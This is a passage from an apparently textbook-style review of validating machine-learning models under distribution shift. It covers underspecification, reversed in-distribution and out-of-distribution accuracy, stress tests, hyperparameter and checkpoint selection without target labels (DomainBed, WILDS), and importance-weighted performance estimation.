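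The problem also affects medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. AUROC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera does not easily explain the difference. Two copies were about equally well calibrated on all four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

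Even simple linear models can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from groups of closely correlated ones. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

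Worst-group accuracy on familiar data may not predict worst-group accuracy elsewhere either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined provenance shift, in which the relation between an example's source and its label changes. Over five training runs, in-distribution worst-group accuracy did not correlate strongly with out-of-distribution worst-group accuracy. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result does not support using one score as a substitute for the other.

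### When the ranking reverses

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy sometimes have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This can happen when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on familiar data but fails elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand.

Suppose an animal's shape indicates the right answer in 80% of photographs anywhere, while the background indicates it in 95% of familiar photographs and 30% of new ones. A model that uses only shape is 80% accurate in both settings. A model that uses the background in a random 40% of cases and shape in the rest is 86% accurate on familiar photographs and 60% accurate on new ones. Validation on familiar photographs would select the second model, even though it is less accurate on new ones.

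Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the Camelyon17 dataset can have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, more passes slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern was clearer with a training method that pushes models to rely on different features, because it produced a wider range of models.

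Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse correlation. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together after the tenth pass, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. They also found inverse correlations in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the usual backgrounds are deliberately swapped between training and testing, so a reversal is not very surprising. In another, models sorted research abstracts into 172 subjects and were tested on abstracts from a different period, which is much closer to an ordinary deployment.

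Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the class, which they call nuisance features. Each may have little influence, but a shift in the data can change many of them at once.

Suppose a linear classifier counts any score above zero as positive and correctly gives an input a score of 5. It also gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 nuisance features. If a shift lowers each of these features by one unit, the score falls by 10 and the classification becomes wrong. With only 100 such features, the score would fall by 1 and the classification would stay correct. Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version of this result for shifts that tend to move features against their weights.

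They then trained more than 400 models on satellite images, after creating an artificial link between region and label and corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised the noisy training set, those with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The correlation was positive without the label noise, and weaker but still positive when models did not fully memorise the noisy data. In a separate simulation with some wrong labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

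A noise level of 0.5 is extreme. In another experiment, with coloured digits, the correlation stayed positive at low noise levels. The results are still a reason to check labels and to be suspicious of a model that fits a noisy training set perfectly.

### Does a trend line show that a benchmark is easy?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues question whether datasets with a trend line test robustness to spurious correlations. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on such correlations, and show that a strong positive trend line should not appear under these conditions. Yet most of the leading OOD datasets they examined have one. If they are right, the success of standard training on these datasets is weak evidence that it avoids spurious correlations.

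If a developer expects only a mild change, such as new photographs collected in the same way, a benchmark with a strong linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data may still be a fair guide. A benchmark without that relationship is not necessarily realistic, since researchers can always construct a shift that breaks it. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the relevant correlations in the data.

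A positive correlation across a whole dataset can also hide a negative one in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,800 models trained on data from four sources and tested on a fifth to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. Across the models, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 test images, about 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

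A model with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can be more accurate overall on an out-of-distribution test set but less accurate on most of its images, if the gains on the remaining images are large enough. Suppose that for every point of ID accuracy gained, accuracy falls by one point on three quarters of the test images and rises by seven points on the other quarter. Overall test accuracy then rises by one point (−0.75 + 1.75).

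The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, even though an algorithm chose the subset to make the correlation as low as possible. The correlation was also negative for models that had played no part in choosing the images, including models with different types of architecture. It stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the images that models misclassified most often. The size of the reversed subset varied greatly between datasets, from 6% of the images in a collection of drawings and photographs to most of the X-rays.

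It is less clear how a hospital should use this result, because the algorithm needs OOD labels and hundreds of trained models, and the subset was not a group that a doctor would easily recognise. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was present in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of all test images. The study is more useful as evidence that an average can mislead than as a way to identify the patients at risk.

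In their study of income predictions, Mattioli and colleagues found that models that predict the same class for everyone could inflate the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All such models have the same accuracy on a given test set, so they share one point on the plot. A line from that point to a cluster of working models can fit well even if ID accuracy doesn't predict which working model is best. Developers should remove models that predict only one class before fitting a line.

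### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary validation score does not measure. In-distribution accuracy can still be used to reject weak candidates, and stress tests then help to separate the rest. There are three main kinds of stress test.

| Stress test | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Scores the model separately on parts of the test set | Accuracy on each skin type |
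| Shifted | Scores it on data that differ in a chosen way | Images from a new type of camera |
| Contrastive | Changes one thing in an input and compares the outputs | "A man is walking" becomes "a woman is walking" |

A contrastive test can show what a model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. In the contrastive test, each version scored how similar a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", was to the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The difference between the two scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with the actual share of women in each profession in some versions, but only about 0.3 in others. A developer who wanted to avoid gender stereotypes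 would have good reason to prefer a version with the lower correlation, but could not have identified one from the ordinary test.

Testing a model on data that differs from its training data can reveal a failure that validation misses. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) trained a small language model to detect fake news and tested it on topics absent from training. Across five training runs, F1 averaged 0.9999 on the validation data but 0.26 on the new topics. The model had learned to recognise signs of where an article came from, and those signs stopped being reliable when the topics changed.

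Much of the failure came from the decision threshold. The model's AUROC on the new topics was still 0.95, so it usually ranked fake and genuine articles in the right order, and its F1 would have been 0.80 with the best threshold for those topics. Finding that threshold, however, required labels from the new topics. The model also ranked the articles less well than a simpler linear model did, with an average precision of 0.86 against 0.95.

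Stress tests need the same statistical care as other validation. The eye-disease test on a new camera used only 287 images, so small differences between models may be noise. D'Amour and colleagues checked for noise in their skin-disease results by shuffling the skin-type labels and measuring how much accuracy varied between models in these random groups. With the real labels, accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not for another that had also looked unusually variable (p = 0.29).

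Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on one kind of image corruption was weakly related to accuracy on others. Developers should therefore test a model under the conditions it is likely to encounter. A clinic that plans to buy new cameras needs a test on images from cameras that weren't used in training, and results on pixelated photographs would be a poor substitute.

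These tests are worth running on several copies of the model trained with different random seeds, even if only one will be released. If the copies' results vary widely, the developer can choose one that passes, but the next retrained version may fail despite having the same validation score, so every later validation has to include the stress tests.

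## Choosing models and hyperparameters without the target data

Suppose a developer trains the same network with 50 different learning rates and wants to release the version that will do best at a new hospital. If the developer has no labelled images from that hospital on which to score the versions, they have to use scores from other hospitals, which helps only if the versions that do well there also tend to do well at the new one.

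*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no selection rule can find the best version of a model for every possible target. Suppose version A classifies an X-ray as ill and version B classifies it as healthy. Now imagine two hospitals where every image is identical to this X-ray. In the first, every patient is ill, so A is always right. In the second, every patient is healthy, so B is always right. The developer's own data are the same in both cases, so any rule leads to the same choice, which is wrong for one of the hospitals. Real hospitals are nothing like this, but a developer still has to assume something about the target to prefer one version to another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is therefore incomplete until its designers specify how to choose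 its hyperparameters.

### Three selection rules

In pooled validation, the developer splits each training domain into a training part and a validation part. They then train a model with each hyperparameter setting on the combined training parts and pick the model with the highest accuracy on the combined validation parts. This makes sense if the target resembles the mix of training domains.

In leave-one-domain-out selection, the developer runs leave-one-domain-out validation for every hyperparameter setting, picks the setting with the highest average score, and uses it to train a final model on all the known domains. This assumes that the known domains and the target come from the same population of domains, and that the developer wants good average performance over that population. With four known domains, this method takes four training runs per setting instead of one.

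In oracle selection, the developer picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target. This is impossible before release if the target has no labels, so researchers use it to estimate how much selection could improve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 evaluations on the target, one for each hyperparameter setting, and did not let it use target labels to decide when to stop training. The score may be too high because it uses target data, or too low because of these limits.

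The three rules can all lead to different choices, as in this hypothetical example with three training hospitals:

| Learning rate | Pooled validation accuracy | Accuracy on each left-out hospital | Average | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 92% | 80%, 78%, 70% | 76% | 75% |
| Medium | 90% | 85%, 83%, 69% | 79% | 74% |
| Low | 89% | 78%, 77%, 76% | 77% | 78% |

Pooled validation selects the high learning rate, leave-one-domain-out the medium one, and the oracle the low one.

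### DomainBed

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used these rules to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets, in a testbed called DomainBed. One method was standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error over all training examples. The others were meant to do better on new domains. The researchers tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and target domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

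No method beat ERM's average accuracy by even one percentage point under any of the three rules. The table gives ERM's accuracy from the July 2020 version of the study. Later versions cover more methods.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six datasets | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 52.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 68.7% | 63.8% |
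| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.7% | 68.9% |

Pooled validation did 3.2 points better than leave-one-domain-out, but about 2.5 of those points come from Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits in two colours. Colour strongly predicts the label in this dataset, but the relation reverses between domains. On the other six datasets, the average difference was less than one point.

Leave-one-domain-out selection can fail badly when a feature's correlation with the label reverses between training domains. Suppose colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 10% in another of equal size, and 90% in the target. A model trained only on the 80% domain will probably learn to follow colour and be right on 10% of images in the other domain. A model trained only on the 10% domain will learn the opposite and be right on 20% of images in the first. The average score is 15%, so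 a learning rate too low for the model to learn anything would score higher, at 50%, and be selected. But the final model trains on both domains together, where colour matches the label in 45% of images and is nearly useless, so a normal learning rate might have worked well.

Colored MNIST also has a large effect on comparisons between methods. The biggest lead over ERM under any selection rule was 0.9 points, for MMD with leave-one-domain-out selection, but MMD was slightly behind ERM on the other six datasets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is meant to make models ignore patterns that change between domains, scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST with oracle selection, against 58.5% for ERM. With pooled validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. Researchers who tuned on target labels could therefore have reported a large improvement that a developer without those labels would not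 get.

Results from a more recent study were similar for single changes to training but better for combinations of changes. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained models to recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. On average, none of the 12 alternative training objectives they tested significantly beat ERM. Some combinations of an alternative objective with other changes did, by up to 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 points for new phone positions. However, Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by their accuracy on the target data, so a developer who has to choose one in advance would probably gain less.

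### Validation domains in WILDS

For most of the WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues set aside separate domains for validation. In iWildCam, for example, they trained on 243 cameras, validated on 32 others and tested on another 48. They used the validation domains to choose both the hyperparameters and when to stop training. For six datasets, they compared this with validation on held-out data from the training domains:

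| Dataset | Measure on the test domains | Selected on familiar domains | Selected on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Satellite land use | Worst-region accuracy | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Satellite poverty maps | Correlation with actual wealth, in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon reviews | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 53.8 |
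| Code completion | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 67.9 |

Selecting models on new domains did at least as well as selecting them on familiar ones in every comparison, but even the Camelyon17 gain is uncertain. Koh and colleagues trained ten models under each rule, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 6.4 points, so the 4.5-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The selection rule also changed the apparent effect of the shift. Models selected on familiar hospitals had an accuracy of 98.7% there and dropped 32.9 points at the test hospital, while models selected on a different new hospital dropped 22.9 points.

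These results are more favourable to new-domain validation than DomainBed's, perhaps partly because the procedures differ. Koh and colleagues scored the same model they later tested. In leave-one-domain-out selection, every scored model lacks one of the domains that the final model trains on. Many DomainBed datasets have four domains, one of which is set aside as the target, so the scored models train on two domains and the final model on three. A hyperparameter setting that suits two domains may not suit three. A score from 32 new cameras also depends less on any single camera than a score from three left-out domains depends on any single domain.

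Reserving domains for validation leaves fewer for training, and the WILDS comparison does not measure the effect of that loss. Under both rules, the models were trained without the validation domains, but a developer who validates on domains already in the training data could train on the reserved domains too. Losing a few domains matters little when the data come from hundreds of cameras, but a great deal when they come from three hospitals.

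### When a validation domain helps

Whether a separate validation domain helps also depends on the kind of shift. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. They trained on three regions of the United States, used hospitals with no recorded region as a validation domain, and tested on the South. The extra domain did not help ERM, which reached an AUROC of 0.871 when models were selected on it and 0.879 when they were selected on pooled validation data from the training regions.

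They then added a misleading feature, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. It was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 90% in the South. Selecting by pooled validation now gave an AUROC of 0.305, worse than guessing, while selecting on the validation domain gave 0.678. When the feature was wrong for 20%, 30% and 40% of patients in the training regions, the two rules gave almost the same AUROC (0.694 and 0.697).

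The validation domain helped when it showed that a feature that looked almost perfect in training was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made this domain intermediate between the training regions and the South. A real developer cannot arrange that, and may not know whether a particular hospital is more like the target than the others.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this correlation shift, meaning that a feature occurs in both training and target data but its relation to the label changes. They contrast it with diversity shift, in which one dataset has features that the other lacks, as when a model trained on photographs classifies sketches. They warn that pooled validation may be unsuitable under correlation shift, because very high accuracy on the training domains often goes with low accuracy elsewhere. Correlation shift cannot fully explain the WILDS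 results, since they class Camelyon17, which had the largest gain, as mainly diversity shift.

### A selection rule tested on new datasets

Researchers can also overfit a selection rule to the benchmarks they develop it on. To avoid this, Zaveri designed a rule on two image datasets and tested it on two others (*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, 2026). For each of eight target domains in the first two datasets, Zaveri trained models with 64 hyperparameter settings and measured each model's target accuracy.

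Under the resulting rule, the developer first keeps the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy, then scores each by its average accuracy on left-out domains minus the standard deviation of those accuracies. In the three-hospital example, this score is 71.7 for the high learning rate, 71.9 for the medium one and 76.2 for the low one. The developer therefore picks the low learning rate, which scores highest because its accuracy is so consistent across hospitals.

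Zaveri fixed the rule before training any models on the new datasets, which had 14 target domains. Four were wildlife camera locations, and ten were car models in computer-generated pictures of back seats. The table uses balanced accuracy to compare the rule with pooled validation.

| Targets | Average gain, in points | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four camera locations | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten car models | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
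| Both datasets, weighted equally | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the overall gain runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, so the rule could help or hurt slightly. The average gain becomes negative (−0.05) if all 14 targets count equally. Results for individual targets ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points for one car model. For every target, the new rule chose a setting that scored better on the left-out training domains than the one pooled validation chose, but only five of these settings also scored better on the target.

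Training noise makes these differences hard to interpret. Zaveri trained a model with each chosen setting five times, using the same five random seeds for both rules. For 11 of the 14 targets, the new rule's choice was better with some seeds and worse with others. A developer who compared the rules using one training run each could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Results on the development datasets suggest that pooled validation is hard to beat because it already achieves most of the possible gain over the median setting. The setting it selected was on average 0.9 points less accurate on the target than the best of the 64, while the best was 2.8 to 9.5 points more accurate than the median. Choosing by average accuracy on left-out domains gave a model 2.1 points below the best.

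A high correlation across many candidates does not guarantee the right choice among the best ones, as with the trend lines for accuracy. On one of the two development datasets, the rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.98 for average accuracy on left-out domains and 0.94 for pooled validation. On the other, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.81, respectively.

After the test, Zaveri compared pooled validation with nine alternatives, including the original rule, across all four datasets. None met the criteria for further testing. When Zaveri chose the best rule on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, the average result was 0.4 points worse than pooled validation. The study used one pretrained network with short training runs, so it does not show that validation on left-out domains fails in general. But in the main test the extra step added 4,896 training runs to the 2,688 needed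 for pooled validation, and a developer would want better evidence of a gain before doing the extra runs.

### Selecting for the worst group

A developer most concerned about the worst-served group can select models by worst-group accuracy. Koh and colleagues did this for the CivilComments data on toxic comments, where all the groups of interest also appear in the validation set.

The drawback is that the lowest group score is noisier than the average. With ten groups of 50 examples and a true accuracy of 80% in each, average accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points, while the lowest group score has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. When there are many candidates, selecting by the lowest score is therefore more likely to favor a model that did well by chance. The developer can reduce this risk by collecting more examples from small groups or by first using the average to rule out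 weak candidates.

Selection for new domains is also difficult because the hardest known domain may be unlike the hardest new one. In an earlier experiment, Zaveri scored each hyperparameter setting by giving equal weight to its average and lowest accuracy across left-out domains. The datasets were PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and product reviews in four categories. For each target, Zaveri ran ten searches of 100 settings, using an algorithm that moves towards settings with good scores.

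The rule changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS (interval −1.03 to +0.83) and −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05), relative to pooled validation. It didn't help much with the hardest targets either. Accuracy on PACS sketches was 53.0%, compared with 52.9% under pooled validation, and average accuracy in the worst review category was 79.85% under both rules. The rule also required three training runs per setting instead of one.

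### Choosing when to stop training

Developers also have to choose among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at intervals during training. They usually release the one with the best validation score. Napoli and Borin measured how much accuracy developers lose by choosing checkpoints without target labels. They trained each model for 10,000 steps and evaluated it every 100. They then compared the checkpoint that had the best average validation accuracy on the training domains to the one that had the best accuracy on the target.

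The best combinations of three changes to standard training improved results on new datasets by 2.31 points when checkpoints were selected by validation on familiar domains, and by 4.31 points when an oracle selected them using target labels. For new phone positions, the gains were 2.00 and 7.61 points. Selection without target labels therefore recovered just over half of the oracle's gain on new datasets and about a quarter of it for new phone positions. One network did 1.03 points worse than standard training with the checkpoints selected by validation, but 2.80 points better with the oracle's.

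These percentages probably overstate how much a better rule could recover. The oracle takes the highest of about 100 target scores, and some of that score is luck. Still, luck seems unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as 5.6 points.

Checkpoints with almost the same accuracy can differ in how reliable their predicted probabilities are. Liu and colleagues keep every checkpoint whose accuracy on validation data from the training domains is within half a point of the best, then choose among these by the quality of their probabilities. In 360 training runs on two datasets, this improved calibration and related measures on the target. Target accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50.

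The accuracy requirement matters because a model that is unsure about everything and nearly always wrong can be well calibrated. When Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by calibration error alone on a dataset of household and office objects, they got the untrained starting network in about 95% of runs, with target accuracy around 2%. Even with the requirement, 14% of runs lost at least one point of target accuracy, out of 540 runs, which included the runs used to develop the rule.

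### Tuning on the out-of-distribution test set

VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about pictures, arranged so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. If most training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most such test questions have the answer "no". A model that guesses from the wording without using the picture should therefore do badly.

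The benchmark had no official validation set, and most researchers used the test set to choose their models. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, show how much this can inflate results. They added a penalty to a standard model for giving the right answer when a question was paired with a random picture, and chose the penalty's weight by test accuracy. The table compares this model with the original and with a program that ignores the pictures and answers at random, favouring answers that were rare in training.

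| Method | Test, all questions | Test, yes/no questions | Test, other than yes/no or number | Held-out training data, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| With penalty, weight chosen on the test set | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| Random answers favouring rare ones | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |

The 55.4% accuracy was higher than any published result they listed. But the model did hardly any better on questions with varied answers, and it was more than ten points worse on familiar data. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where the random program did almost as well. A researcher who tunes on the test set can unintentionally choose the penalty weight that best exploits the reversed answers. A researcher who tuned on held-out training data would have chosen little or no penalty, and the reported accuracy would have stayed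 near 38.8%.

Researchers usually measured performance on familiar data by retraining the model on a more balanced dataset. This hid the damage because the penalty had less effect on that dataset, where accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 57.2%. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both familiar and shifted data.

Tuning on test data does more harm under a distribution shift than under a random split, where the best settings for the validation and test data are usually similar. Under a shift, they can be very different, so even one round of tuning on the target data can give a result that no developer could reproduce without target labels. This problem is separate from the gradual overfitting that comes from repeatedly using one test set.

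### Unequal tuning budgets

A method can also look better because its designers tried more settings. Suppose two methods have the same average accuracy, and each method's accuracy is normally distributed across random hyperparameter settings with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of five settings will score about 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 3.7 points above it. The method tried with 20 settings would therefore lead the one tried with five by about 1.4 points, which is more than any method's average lead over ERM in DomainBed.

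Many earlier papers may have tuned ERM less than the methods they compared it with. Using pooled validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.7% accuracy from ERM on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published method they found, and ERM also scored higher on three other datasets. They suspect that careful tuning, a larger network and more varied training images all contributed. The other methods might have improved with the same changes, so the result does not show that they are worse than ERM.

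The tuning in WILDS favored ERM. Koh and colleagues generally chose hyperparameters for ERM and reused them for three other methods. They also tried three penalty weights for one of these methods and four for another, but left the third at its default. This may partly explain why the alternatives seldom beat ERM. Unequal tuning is probably not the main reason, though, because DomainBed tried 20 settings for every method and also found little advantage over ERM. Even trying the same number of settings is not perfectly fair, because 20 settings cover less of the possible range for a method with more hyperparameters.

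Selection rules can also differ in how much computation they need for each setting. Zaveri tested two rules on 100 settings each, and one needed three times as many training runs as the other. With the same number of runs, a developer could have tried 300 settings using pooled validation.

### What to disclose

To judge a robustness estimate, a reader needs to know how the developer chose the model. The report should name the data and metric used for selection, and state whether they also determined when training stopped. For every method, including the baseline, it should give the range of hyperparameters, the number of settings tried and the number of training runs. If anyone used target labels to make a choice, the report should say so and state how many times they consulted the labels. It should not compare the result with results from methods tuned without target labels.

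To compare methods, readers also need results from several random seeds and each model's accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. Developers who invent a selection rule should report which datasets influenced its design, because a gain on those datasets is weak evidence that the rule will work elsewhere.

This information can fit in a few sentences. A hospital supplier might write: "We tried 40 settings and saved 50 checkpoints for each. We chose the model with the highest average AUROC at two hospitals that we did not use for training. We then scored it once at a third hospital." A reader can work out that the supplier picked from 2,000 candidates, so the chosen model's score at the first two hospitals is probably too high, and the score from the third hospital is the one to use.

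## Estimating performance from unlabelled target data

A hospital considering a diagnostic model can often send the developer a few thousand recent scans before any doctor has had time to label them. The developer can't score the model on these scans, but can predict the score by comparing them with the labelled validation data. Every method of doing this assumes something about how inputs relate to the right answers, and the developer can't confirm that assumption from the unlabelled scans.

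### Importance weighting

Let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss at input x, for example the share of such inputs that it gets wrong. The developer wants the target risk, which is the average of ℓ(x) over the target distribution q, but has labels only for validation examples from the training distribution p. If the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both places, so is ℓ(x), and then

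target risk = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x).

Because the last expression is an average over p, the developer can estimate the target risk by multiplying the loss on each validation example by an importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and averaging the weighted losses. This requires that the input–label relation is unchanged (the covariate shift assumption) and that the validation data cover the target, so that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is.

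Suppose that 80% of the validation photographs were taken by day and 20% at night, and that a model's accuracy is 0.95 on day photographs and 0.70 on night photographs. Its validation accuracy is then 0.90. In the target data, 30% of photographs were taken by day and 70% at night. Each day photograph in the validation set therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each night photograph a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and the estimated accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775.

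Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, because a few examples determine most of it. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². With 1,000 validation photographs, it is

1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390.

The 1,000 photographs are therefore about as informative as 390 labelled ones from the target. The formula is approximate because it ignores the losses. A sample of 390 target photographs would give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, but the weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.3 because the night photographs have most of the weight and the model's results on them vary more.

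The effective sample size falls quickly as coverage gets worse. If only ten of the 1,000 validation photographs were taken at night, it would be about 20. If none were, the developer would have no estimate for 70% of the target. The calculation also assumes that night photographs are alike in the validation set and the target. If nights in the target are foggier, the developer has to weight by fog as well, which usually makes the weights more uneven.

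### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Most inputs don't fall into two obvious groups, so developers have to estimate the weights. One way is to train a second classifier to tell validation inputs from target inputs. If there are equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of coming from the target, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) also estimates the ratio directly, instead of estimating p and q separately and dividing.

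Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the weights to the held-out losses in ordinary cross-validation. They proved that if the true weights are known, holding out one example at a time gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any model and any loss.

One simulation fitted straight lines to noisy points on a curve. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the target inputs on 2, with some overlap. The candidate lines differed in how much weight their training gave to points typical of the target. The lines chosen by weighted cross-validation had an average squared error of 0.077 on the target, close to the best possible 0.069, whereas those chosen by ordinary cross-validation averaged 0.356.

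The gains on real data were much smaller. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller used 14 datasets from five people who controlled a computer with brain signals, which tend to change between sessions. Weighted cross-validation chose a better classifier than ordinary cross-validation on three datasets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and did equally well on the other 11. The gains may have been smaller because the researchers had to estimate the weights.

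### Deep Embedded Validation

Weighting is especially difficult for images, because two sets of photographs can differ in so many ways that a classifier separates them almost perfectly. Nearly all the weights are then close to zero and a few are enormous. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which calculates the weights from a network's internal features instead of the raw images. The networks are trained on both labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and learn features that look similar for both.

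DEV also uses the fact that the true weights average 1 over the training distribution. Suppose that, by chance, 220 of the 1,000 validation photographs in the earlier example were taken at night, instead of 200. With the same weights, the average weight would be 1.0625 and the estimated error 24.6%, compared with a true error of 22.5%. To correct for this, DEV adds η × (average weight − 1) to the estimate, where η is minus the covariance between weighted loss and weight, divided by the variance of the weights. Here η is −0.33, which brings the estimate back to 22.5%.

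Kaichao You and colleagues tested DEV on a dataset with computer-generated training images and target photographs of 12 kinds of object. The table shows the target accuracy of the network each method selected from the same candidates.

| Selection method | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error on labelled source images | 66.4% |
| Importance weighting with features from a standard pretrained network | 54.7% |
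| DEV without the correction for average weight | 70.2% |
| DEV | 72.4% |
| Error on labelled target images | 72.6% |

DEV did almost as well as selection with target labels, while ordinary importance weighting did worse than no weighting. These results cover choosing a model, not estimating its accuracy. Inputs with similar features can also have different labels. If a network gave computer-generated horses and real cows the same features, the weights would be near 1, and DEV would wrongly use the network's accuracy on the horses to estimate its accuracy on the cows.

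### Target-weighted cross-validation

A developer making a map usually knows every place that needs a prediction, and can describe each by its terrain, population density and distance from the nearest measurement. Brenning and Suesse use such descriptions in target-weighted cross-validation, the method they used for their German pollution estimates. They weight the held-out points so that each distance band and each category of terrain or population counts for the same share as it does in the whole map.

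If every held-out station has a close neighbour in the training data, weighting cannot show how well the model predicts at longer distances. Brenning and Suesse therefore hold out one station at a time and remove all others within a radius that varies from test to test. This produces both easy and hard prediction tasks, which they then weight to match those the model faces across the map.

They tested the method on simulated maps with 200 measuring points spread at random, clustered, or concentrated at one end of an environmental gradient. Random cross-validation and spatial blocking had much the same biases as in Linnenbrink and colleagues' simulations. Only target-weighted and importance-weighted cross-validation, both with the varying radius, were nearly unbiased for all three layouts and both prediction models. The choice between the two kinds of weight therefore seems to matter less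 than having suitable held-out tasks.

Matching more characteristics makes the weights less even. With a simple set of characteristics, the effective sample size was 58% of the number of held-out tasks for clustered points and 40% for points concentrated along the gradient. With more variables and finer categories, it fell to 13% and 19%, although the average error of the estimates did not increase. The method also matches each characteristic separately. If half of a map is mountainous and half is far from any station, the weights can reproduce both shares but still get wrong how often remote places are mountainous.

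*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes a related method for other kinds of data. It weights the data to match selected statistics of the target inputs while staying as close as possible to the original distribution, which limits the variance of the weights. Its estimates of target error were 30–70% better than those of existing methods across several shifts.

### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

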